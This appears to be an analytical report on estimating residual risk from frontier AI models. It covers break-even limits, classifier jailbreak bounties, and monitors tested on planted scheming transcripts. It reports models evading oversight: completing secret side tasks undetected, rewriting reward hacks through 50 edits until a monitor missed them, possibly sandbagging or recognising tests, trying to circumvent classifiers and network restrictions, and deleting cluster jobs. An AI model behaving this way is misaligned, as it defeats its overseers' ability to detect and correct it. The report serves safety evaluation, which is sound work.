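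A break-even fraction can also be negative. If the limit were 0.4, pervasive and context-dependent misalignment would exceed it on their own, since together they contribute 0.5. Even perfect safeguards against known misalignment would then not bring the total below the limit.

The same method works for credences. If q is the credence that every u is 0.9, the expected total is 0.6 + 3q, which reaches a limit of 1 when q is about 13%. An assessor with a credence of 10% would approve the model, but one with a credence of 15% would not. It is doubtful that anyone can tell 10% from 15% on a question like this, so an honest assessor should probably say the verdict in this example is too close to call.

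Break-even analysis still requires values for p, H and L. Outsiders can choose their own values and calculate the result, but they can't find the break-even fraction for an actual verdict as long as Anthropic and OpenAI leave L undefined.

### When the fraction doesn't matter

If p × H is below the limit, the break-even fraction is above 1, so the conclusion is the same for every value of u. In the worked example, this happens with any limit above 4.

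Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly argues that today's alignment assessments are not critical, because models at the level of Claude Mythos Preview seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe even before anyone looks at the assessments' results. This argument is about assessments, not safeguards, but if the prior probability of catastrophe is low enough, the estimate of u can't change the conclusion either. People who disagree about how effective Anthropic's monitoring is could then still agree that the risk is low.

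That agreement would not last as models became more dangerous. When inherent risk equals the limit, a developer needs no safeguards. Each tenfold rise above that requires a tenfold cut in u, so u must be no more than 0.1 at ten times the limit and no more than 0.01 at a hundred times. The developer also has to measure u well enough to know that it has achieved the cut.

### Uncertainty about the fraction

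So far u has had a single value in each case. In practice a developer might be fairly sure that its safeguards work very well but admit that they could be much worse than they seem. Suppose it has 90% credence that u is 0.01 and 10% credence that u is 0.5. The expected value is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059

The average fraction is almost six times the most likely value of 0.01, and the unlikely case contributes about 85% of that average. If p and H are fixed, residual risk depends on the average, so a developer that reports only the most likely value understates the risk by a factor of nearly six.

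The average also affects which improvements are worth making. If the developer makes its safeguards ten times better in the good case, lowering u there to 0.001, the average falls only from 0.059 to 0.051. If it instead halves the chance of the bad case, the average falls to 0.035. Checking that the classifiers are switched on everywhere may therefore reduce expected harm more than improving good classifiers. Anthropic's eleven months without classifiers on its contractor platforms suggest that the bad case can happen in practice.

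Averaging u separately from p and H is correct only if u is unrelated to them, and strong covert capabilities would make them related. In the earlier example with three types of misalignment, if inherent risk were 4 in the good case and 8 in the bad case, where every u is 0.9, residual risk would still be 0.6 in the good case but would be 7.2 in the bad case. With 10% credence in the bad case, the expected residual risk would be 1.26. An analyst who instead multiplied the average inherent risk (4.4) by the average overall u (0.225) would get 0.99 and, if the limit were 1, would wrongly approve the model.

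### The chance that the argument is wrong

A developer can also be wrong about u because its whole argument has an unnoticed flaw. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue that this possibility limits how low a risk estimate can credibly be.

Suppose that experts put the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, they have estimated the probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability we actually want is

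P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The experts' figure is P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if their argument is sound. Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and that, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. This possibility adds one in a million to the overall probability, making it about a thousand times the experts' figure. Better calculations within the same argument can lower the experts' figure, but they can't reduce the overall probability below one in a million.

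The rate of flaws may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are not bad enough to retract. They also cite a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, which used an argument of about 30 steps to put the annual risk of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be 0.3%, which is far larger than the estimated risk.

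That argument turned out to be flawed. It relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies under natural particle collisions, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The collider had been running for five years before anyone corrected the flaw. The corrected estimate, though, was below one in a trillion a year. A flawed argument for safety can still have a true conclusion, so P(X | not A) matters as much as the chance of a flaw.

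*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to how courts should treat such claims. It cites a physicist's spoken estimate that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 1 in 10⁴⁰. A probability that small would be safe to ignore, but the chance that the estimate is wrong must be far larger.

The limit matters less for AI in one way, because developers don't claim anything like one in a billion for u. As Ord and colleagues point out, a small chance of error hardly affects a moderately high estimate, perhaps turning 10% into 10.001%. But the chance of error is much larger for AI. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) considers an argument that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and says that even 95% confidence would probably be very hard to achieve. It adds that 95% could be far too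 low for a high-risk system.

Suppose an argument about safeguards has a 10% chance of being flawed, and that u is 0.9 if the argument is flawed. A developer that claims a u of 0.1 should expect 0.18. If it lowers its claim a hundredfold, to 0.001, it should still expect 0.091. With a 10% chance of a flaw, no claim can bring the expected u below 0.09.

A claim of a lower u may also be less certain. Suppose a developer can claim a u of 0.01 with 80% confidence or a u of 0.1 with 95% confidence, and that u is 0.9 if the claim is wrong. The expected u is about 0.19 for the first claim and 0.14 for the second, so the developer has a better case for safety if it makes the second claim.

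Long arguments are at a disadvantage for the same reason. For example, Anthropic's main argument about reversible harm inside the company has four steps. If each step had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, there would be an 81% chance that all four were right. The remaining 19% is the chance that the argument fails as stated. It isn't a value of u, since the safeguards might prevent some harm even if a step failed.

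Nobody has good statistics on how often such arguments fail. Anthropic's Sam Bowman explains in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the company chose the term "risk report" instead of "safety case" partly for this reason. In older fields, a safety case usually implies rigorous methods and decades of failure data, which AI safety lacks. Only a handful of reports exist so far, and Anthropic has already had to correct one of them, when it changed February's rating for known weapons. One correction can't establish a failure rate, but it would be unlikely among so few reports if the rate were one in a thousand.

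### Replies to the flawed-argument limit

One reply is that an error could just as well mean that the true risk is lower than the estimate. Ord and colleagues accept this in general but answer that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any other value is higher. Their answer works for a u of 0.001 but is much weaker for a u of 0.5, where the safeguards might easily be better than the developer thinks.

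A second argument that a risk is low helps if it is independent of the first, because both would have to fail. This is a response to the objection that no amount of work could show that a risk is low, since every argument might be flawed. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for using several arguments, each later one covering the case in which the previous ones fail: any black holes would evaporate, stable ones would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and even stable, neutral ones would either consume the Earth too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

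Anthropic also gives several arguments about misalignment, but many of them depend on its claim that models lack strong covert capabilities. Two independent arguments that each have a 10% chance of failing will both fail only 1% of the time. If both depend on a premise with a 5% chance of being false, they will both fail at least 5% of the time. So the number of arguments in a risk report is a poor guide to how much doubt remains.

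Critics also worry that the reasoning would forbid almost everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that *not* dropping the pencil seems equally likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel out. That doesn't carry over to a capable model with weak safeguards, where there are plausible ways for the release to cause harm. (There may also be harms from holding a model back, but a developer has to argue for those too.)

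A related objection is "Pascal's mugging", in which someone describes a disaster so large that even a minuscule probability of it seems decisive. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this hardly applies to AI, because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. It also defends the use of rough probabilities. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either, and risk managers often have to rely on contested expert judgement because doing nothing is also a choice.

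This is a good defence of using judgement, but it doesn't justify any particular number. A sceptic can fairly ask why the chance of a flaw should be 10% and not 1%, and in the worked example that choice may determine the conclusion. The best response is probably to publish the result for several values, so that readers can see how high the chance of a flaw can be before the conclusion changes.

Finally, Ord and colleagues address the possibility that their own argument is flawed. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the original estimate of one in a billion is right, and a 10% chance that their estimate of one in a million is right. The combined estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the original. So even a reader who is mostly unconvinced should not take very low estimates at face value.

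### What words hide

In September 2026 Anthropic again attributed the move from "very low" to "low" in its misalignment rating to "increased uncertainty" after the cybersecurity incidents.

Anthropic presents this as caution, but if risk means expected harm, the estimate should already include uncertainty about safeguards. In the worked example, the best guess stays at 0.6, while a 10% chance of widespread failure raises the expected total to 0.9. If "very low" ended at 0.8, "low" would be the correct rating without any added caution. thezvi comes close to this view, since he would rate the risk "low" because of uncertainty even if he accepted all of Anthropic's central claims. But without defined boundaries between ratings, a reader can't tell whether a small or a large doubt changed the rating.

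The ratings of individual factors are just as hard to interpret. "Likely to be mitigated" could mean that Anthropic has an 80% chance of preventing all of the harm, or that it is almost certain to prevent 80% of it. Both give an expected u of 0.2, but the first leaves a 20% chance of the full harm, while the second makes it almost certain that some harm gets through.

The words also cover a wide range of values. Suppose that "likely" means 60% to 90% and "somewhat likely" means 50% to 70%. In the worked example, u would then be between 0.1 and 0.4 for known and context-dependent misalignment, and between 0.3 and 0.5 for pervasive misalignment. The total could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.7, so with a limit of 1, two people could agree on every word of the assessment and still disagree about whether the model is safe enough.

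## How is a safeguard's performance measured?

Anthropic describes the overall effectiveness of its mitigations in words, but publishes many figures for how particular safeguards perform in tests. The tests measure different things, so a safeguard can score well on one and badly on another.

| Method | What testers count | Who attacks or tests | What a good result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | Share of stored attacks blocked | Nobody live; testers assemble the attacks beforehand | The safeguard stops attacks like those in the set |
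| Expert red-teaming | Hours until someone succeeds | Skilled people who adapt as they go | People of that skill need about that much effort |
| Bug bounty | Valid reports of weaknesses | Outsiders working for a reward | Those who tried found little at that price |
| Production monitoring | Flagged events in real use | Real users, or the model itself | Behaviour that the monitor recognises is rare |
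| Planted test cases | Share of known bad transcripts flagged | Testers who write, generate or collect the transcripts | The monitor recognises behaviour like the planted cases |
| Government testing | Varies with the test | Public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute | Someone other than the developer got the result |

### The 2025 classifier study

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) introduced the method behind Anthropic's classifier guards. The researchers wrote rules describing permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate examples of both, and trained classifiers on the examples. One classifier reads the user's input, and another reads the model's answer as it is being written and can stop it partway.

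Researchers invited 405 people to a bug bounty to test a prototype safeguard. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a report could earn up to $15,000. About 183 people actively participated. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

A language model graded each answer against what an unguarded model would have given, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as many points as that model's answer. None of the 113 reports had passing answers to all ten questions, and nine had passing answers to more than six. When the researchers required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report had more than five passing answers.

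A classifier scores each exchange and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also turns away more innocent users. One prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The share of attacks blocked therefore means little without the rate of false refusals.

Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers for chemical weapons and adjusted the thresholds. They tested these on a fixed set of 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used methods absent from the training data. The model blocked 95% of the attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), though the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more computation.

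These results come from different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking a classifier that refused 44% of traffic, while the version that users might have tolerated was tested only against automated attacks in this study.

Block rates also need a baseline. In a sample of attempts from the bounty, about 16% got a harmful answer from an unguarded model, about 14% from a model with ordinary safety training, and only 0.5% from a model with both classifiers. The classifiers therefore stopped about 96% of the attempts that would have worked without them. That is still a very good result, but it lets through seven times as many of those attempts as the 99.5% block rate calculated without a baseline would.

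### Hours of effort

People can respond to a defence in ways that a fixed set of attacks can't. Anthropic ran a public challenge in which anyone could attack a classifier meant to block questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past it on the first of eight questions, four got past it on all eight. Those four each took an estimated 33 hours or more, and 50 on average.

That mean covers only the four participants who succeeded. The other 335 stopped before finishing, so a typical participant would presumably have needed longer than 50 hours. For the defender, the shortest time arguably matters more than the mean, because one person who succeeds can share the method with everyone else.

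Participants had one advantage over a real attacker, because they got feedback from an automatic grader on how well they were doing. On the sixth question they needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. A novice trying to make a weapon would have nobody to tell him which answers were correct. The successful answers were also less detailed than an unguarded model's, averaging 4.8 points compared with 7.0, partly because participants moved on as soon as they passed.

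Total hours can be a misleading measure of effort. If an attack takes 33 hours of continuous learning, a hundred people who each give up after 20 hours will not find it. The 4,720 hours in the 2025 study average about 26 for each of the 183 active participants, which is less than any of the four winners of the public challenge needed. This comparison is rough because the two groups attacked different classifiers.

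Anthropic also warned that neither result necessarily applied to the classifiers it deployed in May 2025. Those classifiers were smaller and designed to produce fewer false refusals, so they might have been easier to bypass.

### The classifiers of 2026

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four generations of the system with similar bounties. In the production version, a check that uses very little compute monitors the guarded model's internal activity during every exchange. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more compute, and the system then combines the two scores.

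The researchers call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the guarded model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per million attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (older system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 0.073% | 100 |
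| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is large and hard to dispute. A cheaper safeguard is also easier to run on all traffic, so the saving may improve coverage.

The evidence that the newer system is more robust is weaker than it looks from the rates. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk vulnerabilities, and the bounty hunters found one. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the newer one would occur about one time in seven. The researchers also changed the questions and payments between some of the tests. The production version is quite likely better, but these counts can't establish that it is almost four times better.

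Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the production version in about 1,736 hours. They also found none for the two-stage system that produced answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's. But Cunningham and colleagues add that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result was accurate for its participants but underestimated what better-equipped attackers could do.

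### What a bounty can show

Anthropic considered the cost of an attack when it set its bounty. In 2025 it calculated that a top reward of $26,000 for 50 hours of work came to $520 an hour. At the current maximum of $45,000, the same effort would earn $900 an hour. If few people submit reports at that rate of pay, either weaknesses are hard to find or the people who could find them prefer other work. Published results rarely show which explanation is correct.

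Payment rules also influence what participants look for. In the 2025 study, participants earned money once an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to improve it further. Participants seem to have produced many of the highest-scoring reports by exploiting weaknesses in the grading, and these reports were less useful than their scores implied. A bounty can therefore understate or overstate harmful output.

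One apparent universal jailbreak in that study came from an implementation error that let participants keep receiving some text after the classifier had flagged the answer. Live testing revealed the error because it covered the whole system. A fixed test of the classifier alone would have recorded a success, because the classifier had recognised the content.

### When nobody gets through

Many of the best results consist of zero failures, and a simple rule gives the most that such a result can support. Suppose that testers make n independent attempts and all of them fail to get past a safeguard. If each attempt has a true chance f of success, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on f is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

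(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) ≈ −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so

f ≈ 3/n

With no successes in 300 attempts, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. To claim that it is below 0.1%, they would need 3,000 attempts without a success. Small tests support only weak claims, since after 20 attempts without a success, the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

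The rule assumes that each attempt is drawn independently from the same population as the attacks the safeguard will face. If 300 attempts are minor variations on three methods, the evidence may be closer to three trials than to 300, and three trials with no successful attack are compatible with an attack success rate of 63%.

The assumption fails more badly when attackers learn. They use each refusal to choose the next attempt, so their chance of success can rise over time. They also look for the weakest point instead of sampling at random. Once they find a method that works, they can reuse it, and their success rate may jump from nearly zero to nearly 100%.

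A mechanical calculation from 198,000 attempts on the production classifier without a universal jailbreak would put the chance of one per attempt below about 1 in 66,000. But this figure is almost no help in judging whether a determined group could find one in a month. Experts broke the two-stage system even though 569,000 bounty attempts had produced no comparable success.

### Planting bad behaviour for monitors to find

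Known cases of serious misbehaviour by a model are too rare to test a monitor properly. Testers therefore plant transcripts they know to be bad and count how many the monitor flags.

Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview includes a detailed set of such results. The figures below cover the monitor that reads both prompts and answers. The earlier version gave a verdict immediately, while the later one reasons in writing first. SHADE-Arena and Minimal-LinuxBench are tests in which a model tries to complete a secret side task along with its assigned work.

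| Transcripts | Flagged by earlier version | Flagged by later version |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic examples of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| SHADE-Arena attempts with extended reasoning | 94% | 97% |
| Successful side tasks in Minimal-LinuxBench (69 cases) | 70% | 93% |
| MonitorBench Hard (20 cases, 3 runs each) | 90% | 87% |
| Real internal transcripts chosen for recklessness or security risk (7 cases) | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
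| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

The later version catches more in most rows but flags about three times as much ordinary traffic. It does worse in some rows, but the samples there are too small for the difference to mean much. Detection also depends on the monitor and the material. A separate monitor that reads only the model's output flagged 96% of SHADE-Arena conversations selected for stealth but 72% of synthetic examples of misaligned reasoning.

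A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the monitor that reads both prompts and answers. Of ten strategies that took a person moderate effort to devise, the earlier version of the monitor caught five and the later version caught the equivalent of seven and a half. Both versions caught almost none of the attacks that used the tester's best strategy. The monitor caught 14 of 15 attacks devised by models.

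An average over these results would be uninformative. The monitor will probably catch a misaligned model that behaves like the models in the test, but if the model learns the best human strategy, the monitor will probably miss it every time. Anthropic thinks the model is unlikely to find or use such a strategy without being told about it, and this judgement matters more for Claim 5 than the detection rates do.

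### From a flag to a person

A flag helps only if someone acts on it, and the first stage of monitoring produces far too many flags for people to read. A second stage filters out about 95% of them and summarises the rest. About 30 transcript summaries a week reach a researcher.

The filter also discards some real cases. When Anthropic inserted five transcripts from an internal red-teaming exercise into a day's traffic, the second stage forwarded four of them. That is a rate of 80%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 99%.

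As an invented example, suppose that ten of a million exchanges are bad, and that the first stage flags 10,000 exchanges, including nine of the bad ones. If the second stage then removes 95% of the flags but keeps 80% of the real cases, reviewers face 500 flags, of which about 7 are real. The chance that a given flag is real rises from about 1 in 1,100 to about 1 in 70, but the number of bad exchanges that nobody sees also rises, from one to about three. The second stage still looks worthwhile, since people could not have read 10,000 flags properly anyway.

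Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The first stage flagged both incidents, but the second stage did not bring either to a researcher's attention. The full system did alert researchers to several of the most important dangerous actions from the model's internal use, and to some dishonesty that nobody had noticed by other means.

Anthropic regularly changes the second-stage filters without remeasuring how many real cases they keep. It also did not test the whole chain, from the first flag to human review, on transcripts designed to evade it. The published figures therefore describe only parts of the system as it was in April. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents, which improves coverage but does not change the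 monitors' detection rate.

### Monitoring during training

A different set of monitors checks models during training. The main concern there is reward hacking, where a model gets its reward without doing the task as intended. Anthropic tested one key component of this monitoring on realistic reward hacks. The component detected about 90% of them often enough that staff would have treated them as a severe issue. It also reliably detected several published datasets known to make models misaligned.

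Anthropic then gave Mythos Preview transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably caught and asked it to rewrite them to be less noticeable. With a single rewrite, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but every hack stayed above the threshold for a severe issue. When the model could see the monitor's reasoning and make up to 50 edits, about 40% of the hacks fell below the threshold.

The monitor and the underlying behaviour stayed the same, so this is unusually clear evidence of how much a result depends on the attacker's chance to learn. Anthropic considers the 50-edit test unrealistically harsh because it does not train its models against this monitor, so a model in training should not receive this kind of feedback. That is a good reason to give the test less weight, as long as training and monitoring stay separate.

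thezvi argues that a developer that knows what it will measure is likely to influence the result, often in subtle ways. The separation is also Anthropic's answer to this worry. Anthropic says it treats its monitors and audits as a held-out test. When they reveal a problem, staff build a separate evaluation to work on, and they train the model on a third set of data. But a technical error let the software that assigns rewards see the model's private reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. Anthropic doesn't know how much this affected the model's reasoning, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to keep secrets.

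### Secret side tasks and planted models

Tests with secret side tasks can also measure the model instead of the monitor, by counting how often the model completes the side task without being detected. On SHADE-Arena, Mythos Preview did this in about 3.8% of transcripts with long reasoning, up from about 0% for earlier models. On Minimal-LinuxBench, its rate was close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, slightly above or below depending on the setting.

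These low rates are part of the evidence for Claim 1, that models lack strong covert capabilities. They could be too low or too high. The test may be unrealistically hard because the instructions put the secret in the prompt, where the model may be more likely to mention it than if it had a hidden goal of its own. Mythos Preview can also probably tell that it is being tested, and Anthropic can't rule out the deliberate underperformance that thezvi worries about. A version trained to comply with harmful requests did slightly worse, which is evidence against one motive for underperforming but not against others.

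Researchers can also train a model to be misaligned and test whether an audit finds it. In one exercise, a person working with an automated agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to undermine it, and did not flag either of two harmless ones. In another, an automated audit found the planted quirk in 7 of 10 models without human help. A more recent audit missed a model that misbehaved only under conditions the audit did not include, although Anthropic's monitoring did detect the misbehaviour. Such audits mostly inform the estimate of p, the chance that a model is misaligned, whereas tests of monitors help estimate u.

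### Counting events in real use

Production monitoring counts what happens in actual use, so it doesn't rely on artificial test cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model tried to circumvent safety classifiers or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. Anthropic found no sandbagging, malicious actions or evasion of oversight.

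Such a count includes only what the monitor catches. If the monitor detects a share d of the relevant events, then

observed rate = true rate × d

If d is the share of cases the monitor catches, an observed rate of 0.01% corresponds to a true rate of 0.011% when d is 0.9, and of 0.1% when d is 0.1. For behaviour that is never detected, the 3/n rule becomes 3/(n × d). A million completions with no detections support a rate below 3 in a million with a perfect monitor, and below 6 in a million with one that catches half the cases. If the model can hide a behaviour completely, d is 0 and no amount of traffic can bound its rate. Developers therefore need planted cases to interpret their production data.

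A developer that already knows of some bad cases in its old records can partly check the detection rate d by seeing whether a search finds them again. Anthropic reports that its search of 481 million transcripts for cybersecurity incidents found all four known incidents. That is reassuring, but four out of four is compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%, and Anthropic knew about those incidents when it designed the search.

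Production data are most useful for measuring how much a classifier burdens users. Cunningham and colleagues ran a production classifier on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those queries may have been harmful, so the rate of false refusals could be lower.

### Tests by governments

Government testers have no product to sell, which makes their results valuable even when they use the same methods as a developer. The UK AI Security Institute tested Opus 5 on simulated computer networks and contributed to the alignment assessment. Those tests mainly measured what the model can do and is inclined to do. The institute's hacking runs in July did the same. They showed how a model might behave without its normal safeguards, but did not measure how often those safeguards would have worked.

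Governments have tested classifiers too. Cunningham and colleagues thank the British institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking versions of their system, but don't report those results separately. Readers therefore can't tell whether the government teams found more than the bounty hunters did.

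## Why is a test score not a fraction of harm prevented?

A classifier that blocks 95% of dangerous requests in a test might prevent almost all of the harm or very little of it, because the block rate is a share of requests rather than of expected harm. To estimate u, the unmitigated fraction of expected harm, from the block rate, an analyst has to assume what attackers need, how they respond to a refusal and where the safeguards are running, and these assumptions can affect the estimate more than the block rate does.

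### Requests and campaigns

Suppose that an attacker needs answers to 30 questions and gets three tries at each. The classifier blocks 95% of tries, independently of each other. His chance of getting an answer to any one question is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, and his chance of getting all 30 is

(1 − 0.95³)³⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻²⁶

which is practically impossible. (He should still expect about four answers, which might save him some work.)

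Now suppose he also has a 10% chance of finding a universal jailbreak that works on all 30 questions. His chance of getting all 30 answers is then about 10%. A tester who tried a sample of ordinary attacks could report the same 95% block rate in both cases.

If a safeguard blocks 95% of attempts, an attacker who tries each of the 30 questions 100 times has an 84% chance of getting all the answers, even without a universal method. The safeguard therefore protects against a patient attacker only if something else, such as account bans, limits the number of tries.

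Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report describes a test that applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions, producing about 10,000 test cases. The company's classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. Anthropic also expected a public jailbreak to be available on at most 1 in every 5 to 10 days. Someone who treated the block rate as mitigation effectiveness would set u at 0.003. Someone who assumed that attackers succeed on exactly the days when a public jailbreak is expected to be available would set u at up to 0.1 or 0.2, upper limits at least 33 times higher. Both readings are too simple, but we can't tell from the block rate alone which is closer.

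Block rates also depend on the questions. The same classifiers blocked 64.6% of WMDP, a public set of questions that stand in for weapons knowledge, 72.3% of a virology test, and everything from Anthropic's own trial on planning an attack. The two lower figures aren't alarming, because those public tests leave out the most dangerous material and Anthropic did not aim to block all of the rest. But an outsider who saw only one of the three figures could get a very different impression of the classifiers depending on which one it was.

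### Coverage

A guard can block only what passes through it. If it stops 99% of the dangerous traffic it sees, but sees only 95% of the traffic, then

u = 1 − 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.06

as long as the harm is spread evenly. Most of the remaining harm comes from traffic that the guard never sees. Improving the guard so that it stops 99.9% would lower u only to 0.051, while extending its coverage to 99% would lower u to 0.02.

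The harm may well be spread unevenly. If the uncovered 5% of traffic carries 20% of the expected harm, u is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.01, or about 0.21. An attacker who knows about the gap will use it, and for him u is 1. For a gap like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms, who was using the uncovered service therefore matters more than what share of traffic it carried.

### Weighting by harm

In a block rate, every request counts equally. In u, each attacker counts in proportion to the harm he would do. Let h be the harm that one attacker would do with an unguarded model, and let u be the fraction of it that the safeguards would fail to prevent. The average over all attackers is

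E[h × u] = E[h] × E[u] + Cov(h, u)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the attackers who would do the most harm are also the best at evading safeguards. An analyst who simply multiplies the two averages leaves this term out and underestimates the harm. Here is an invented example:

| Attackers | Share of all attackers | Harm without safeguards (h) | Unmitigated fraction (u) |
|---|---|---|---|
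| Unskilled | 90% | 1 | 0.02 |
| Skilled | 10% | 50 | 0.5 |

The average h is 5.9 and the average u is 0.068, so their product is 0.40. The expected harm is 2.52, more than six times as much. The safeguards therefore prevent 57% of the harm, rather than the 93% implied by an unweighted average.

The covariance could also be negative. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* concentrates on lone attackers without expertise, partly because experts and well-funded groups can plausibly make dangerous pathogens already. If you multiply out the paper's central estimates, almost nine tenths of the risk that AI adds comes from people without a doctorate in laboratory biology. So if h counts only the harm that a model adds, the best biologists may have a fairly low h. But skill in biology is different from skill in jailbreaking, so the attackers who most need a model's help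 might still be good at getting round its safeguards.

Questions differ, as attackers do, and Anthropic says that some are easier to jailbreak than others. If the questions an attacker needs are among the easier ones, an average block rate overstates the protection.

### Attackers who give up or switch

A safeguard can prevent harm without permanently blocking anything if getting round it takes so long that attackers give up. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates how long people would persist with a biological weapon. Of those willing to work on it for at least a month, 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six months and 8% for a year. About half of them drop out whenever the time doubles, so the number still working is inversely proportional to the time needed. If a project takes t months and evading the safeguards adds d months, then

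u = t / (t + d)

A six-month delay to a six-month project halves the number of people who finish, so u is 0.5. The four winners of Anthropic's public challenge needed 50 hours on average, a little more than a week of full-time work, and adding that to a six-month project gives a u of about 0.95. On this reasoning, the time a skilled person needs to find a universal jailbreak hardly deters anyone, and the classifiers protect mainly because most people never find one.

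The evidence for this pattern of giving up is thin. It comes mostly from bomb plots, other terrorist cases and a survey, and the paper uses diets and gym memberships as a sanity check.

Attackers may also switch to another method. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed several times to make biological agents such as anthrax, and then made sarin gas instead. Suppose that u₀ is the unmitigated fraction before anyone switches, that a proportion s of the blocked attackers switch, and that their new method does a fraction r of the original harm. Then

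u = u₀ + (1 − u₀) × s × r

If u₀ is 0.1 and half of the blocked attackers switch to a method that is a fifth as harmful, u rises to 0.19. If they instead switch to a rival's equally capable but unguarded model, r is 1 and u rises to 0.55, even though the classifier's block rate hasn't changed.

A block rate can also understate how much protection a safeguard provides. Some people never try to misuse a model because they expect to fail, and they don't appear in any test or log. Safeguards known to be strong may deter more people.

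### Tests that the model recognises

If a model recognises a test, it may behave better there than in real use. Suppose it recognises 80% of test attacks and refuses 99% of those, but refuses only 90% of the attacks it takes to be real. It refuses 97.2% of attacks in the test but 90% in real use, so the share of attacks that succeed is 3.6 times as high in real use as in the test.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk of misuse low. Part of the argument, which the developer must defend, is that the model behaves in tests as it does in deployment. The developer can argue that red-teamers attack nearly the same system that customers use, so only something unusual, such as the model faking good behaviour, could make it behave very differently. Clymer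 and colleagues think such faking is unlikely, because a model would hardly have goals that involved helping novices cause mass harm, and because models did not seem able to fake reliably enough to pass safety testing.

The point about goals is still fairly convincing for misuse. The point about ability is weaker than it was in May 2025, because Anthropic thinks Claude Mythos Preview can probably tell when it is in a test. Even without a sinister goal, a model may more readily refuse prompts that look like tests if training rewarded refusals mainly on those prompts.

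This matters most for safeguards that depend on the model's own behaviour, such as refusal training. It matters less for a separate classifier that applies the same threshold to every exchange, though the attacks in the test must still be realistic. The argument about goals doesn't apply to misalignment, where testers are trying to discover the model's goals.

### Harm that nobody can undo

A test of a monitor counts a success as soon as the monitor raises a flag, even if a real flag would have come too late. If the monitor has a chance d of catching an attack, and the response can then avert a share v of the harm, the unmitigated fraction is

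u = 1 − d × v

With a 90% chance of detection, u is 0.1 if the response can avert all the harm, but 0.73 if the response comes in time to avert only 30%.

In 2025 Anthropic could train a new classifier on variations of a reported jailbreak in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another hour or two, although deployment could take days. In one experiment, it trained a classifier on the earlier half of about 16,000 red-teaming prompts, and the success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. A response that takes days is quick compared with a weapons project that takes months, but Clymer and colleagues leave open how to handle threats that unfold too fast for a response.

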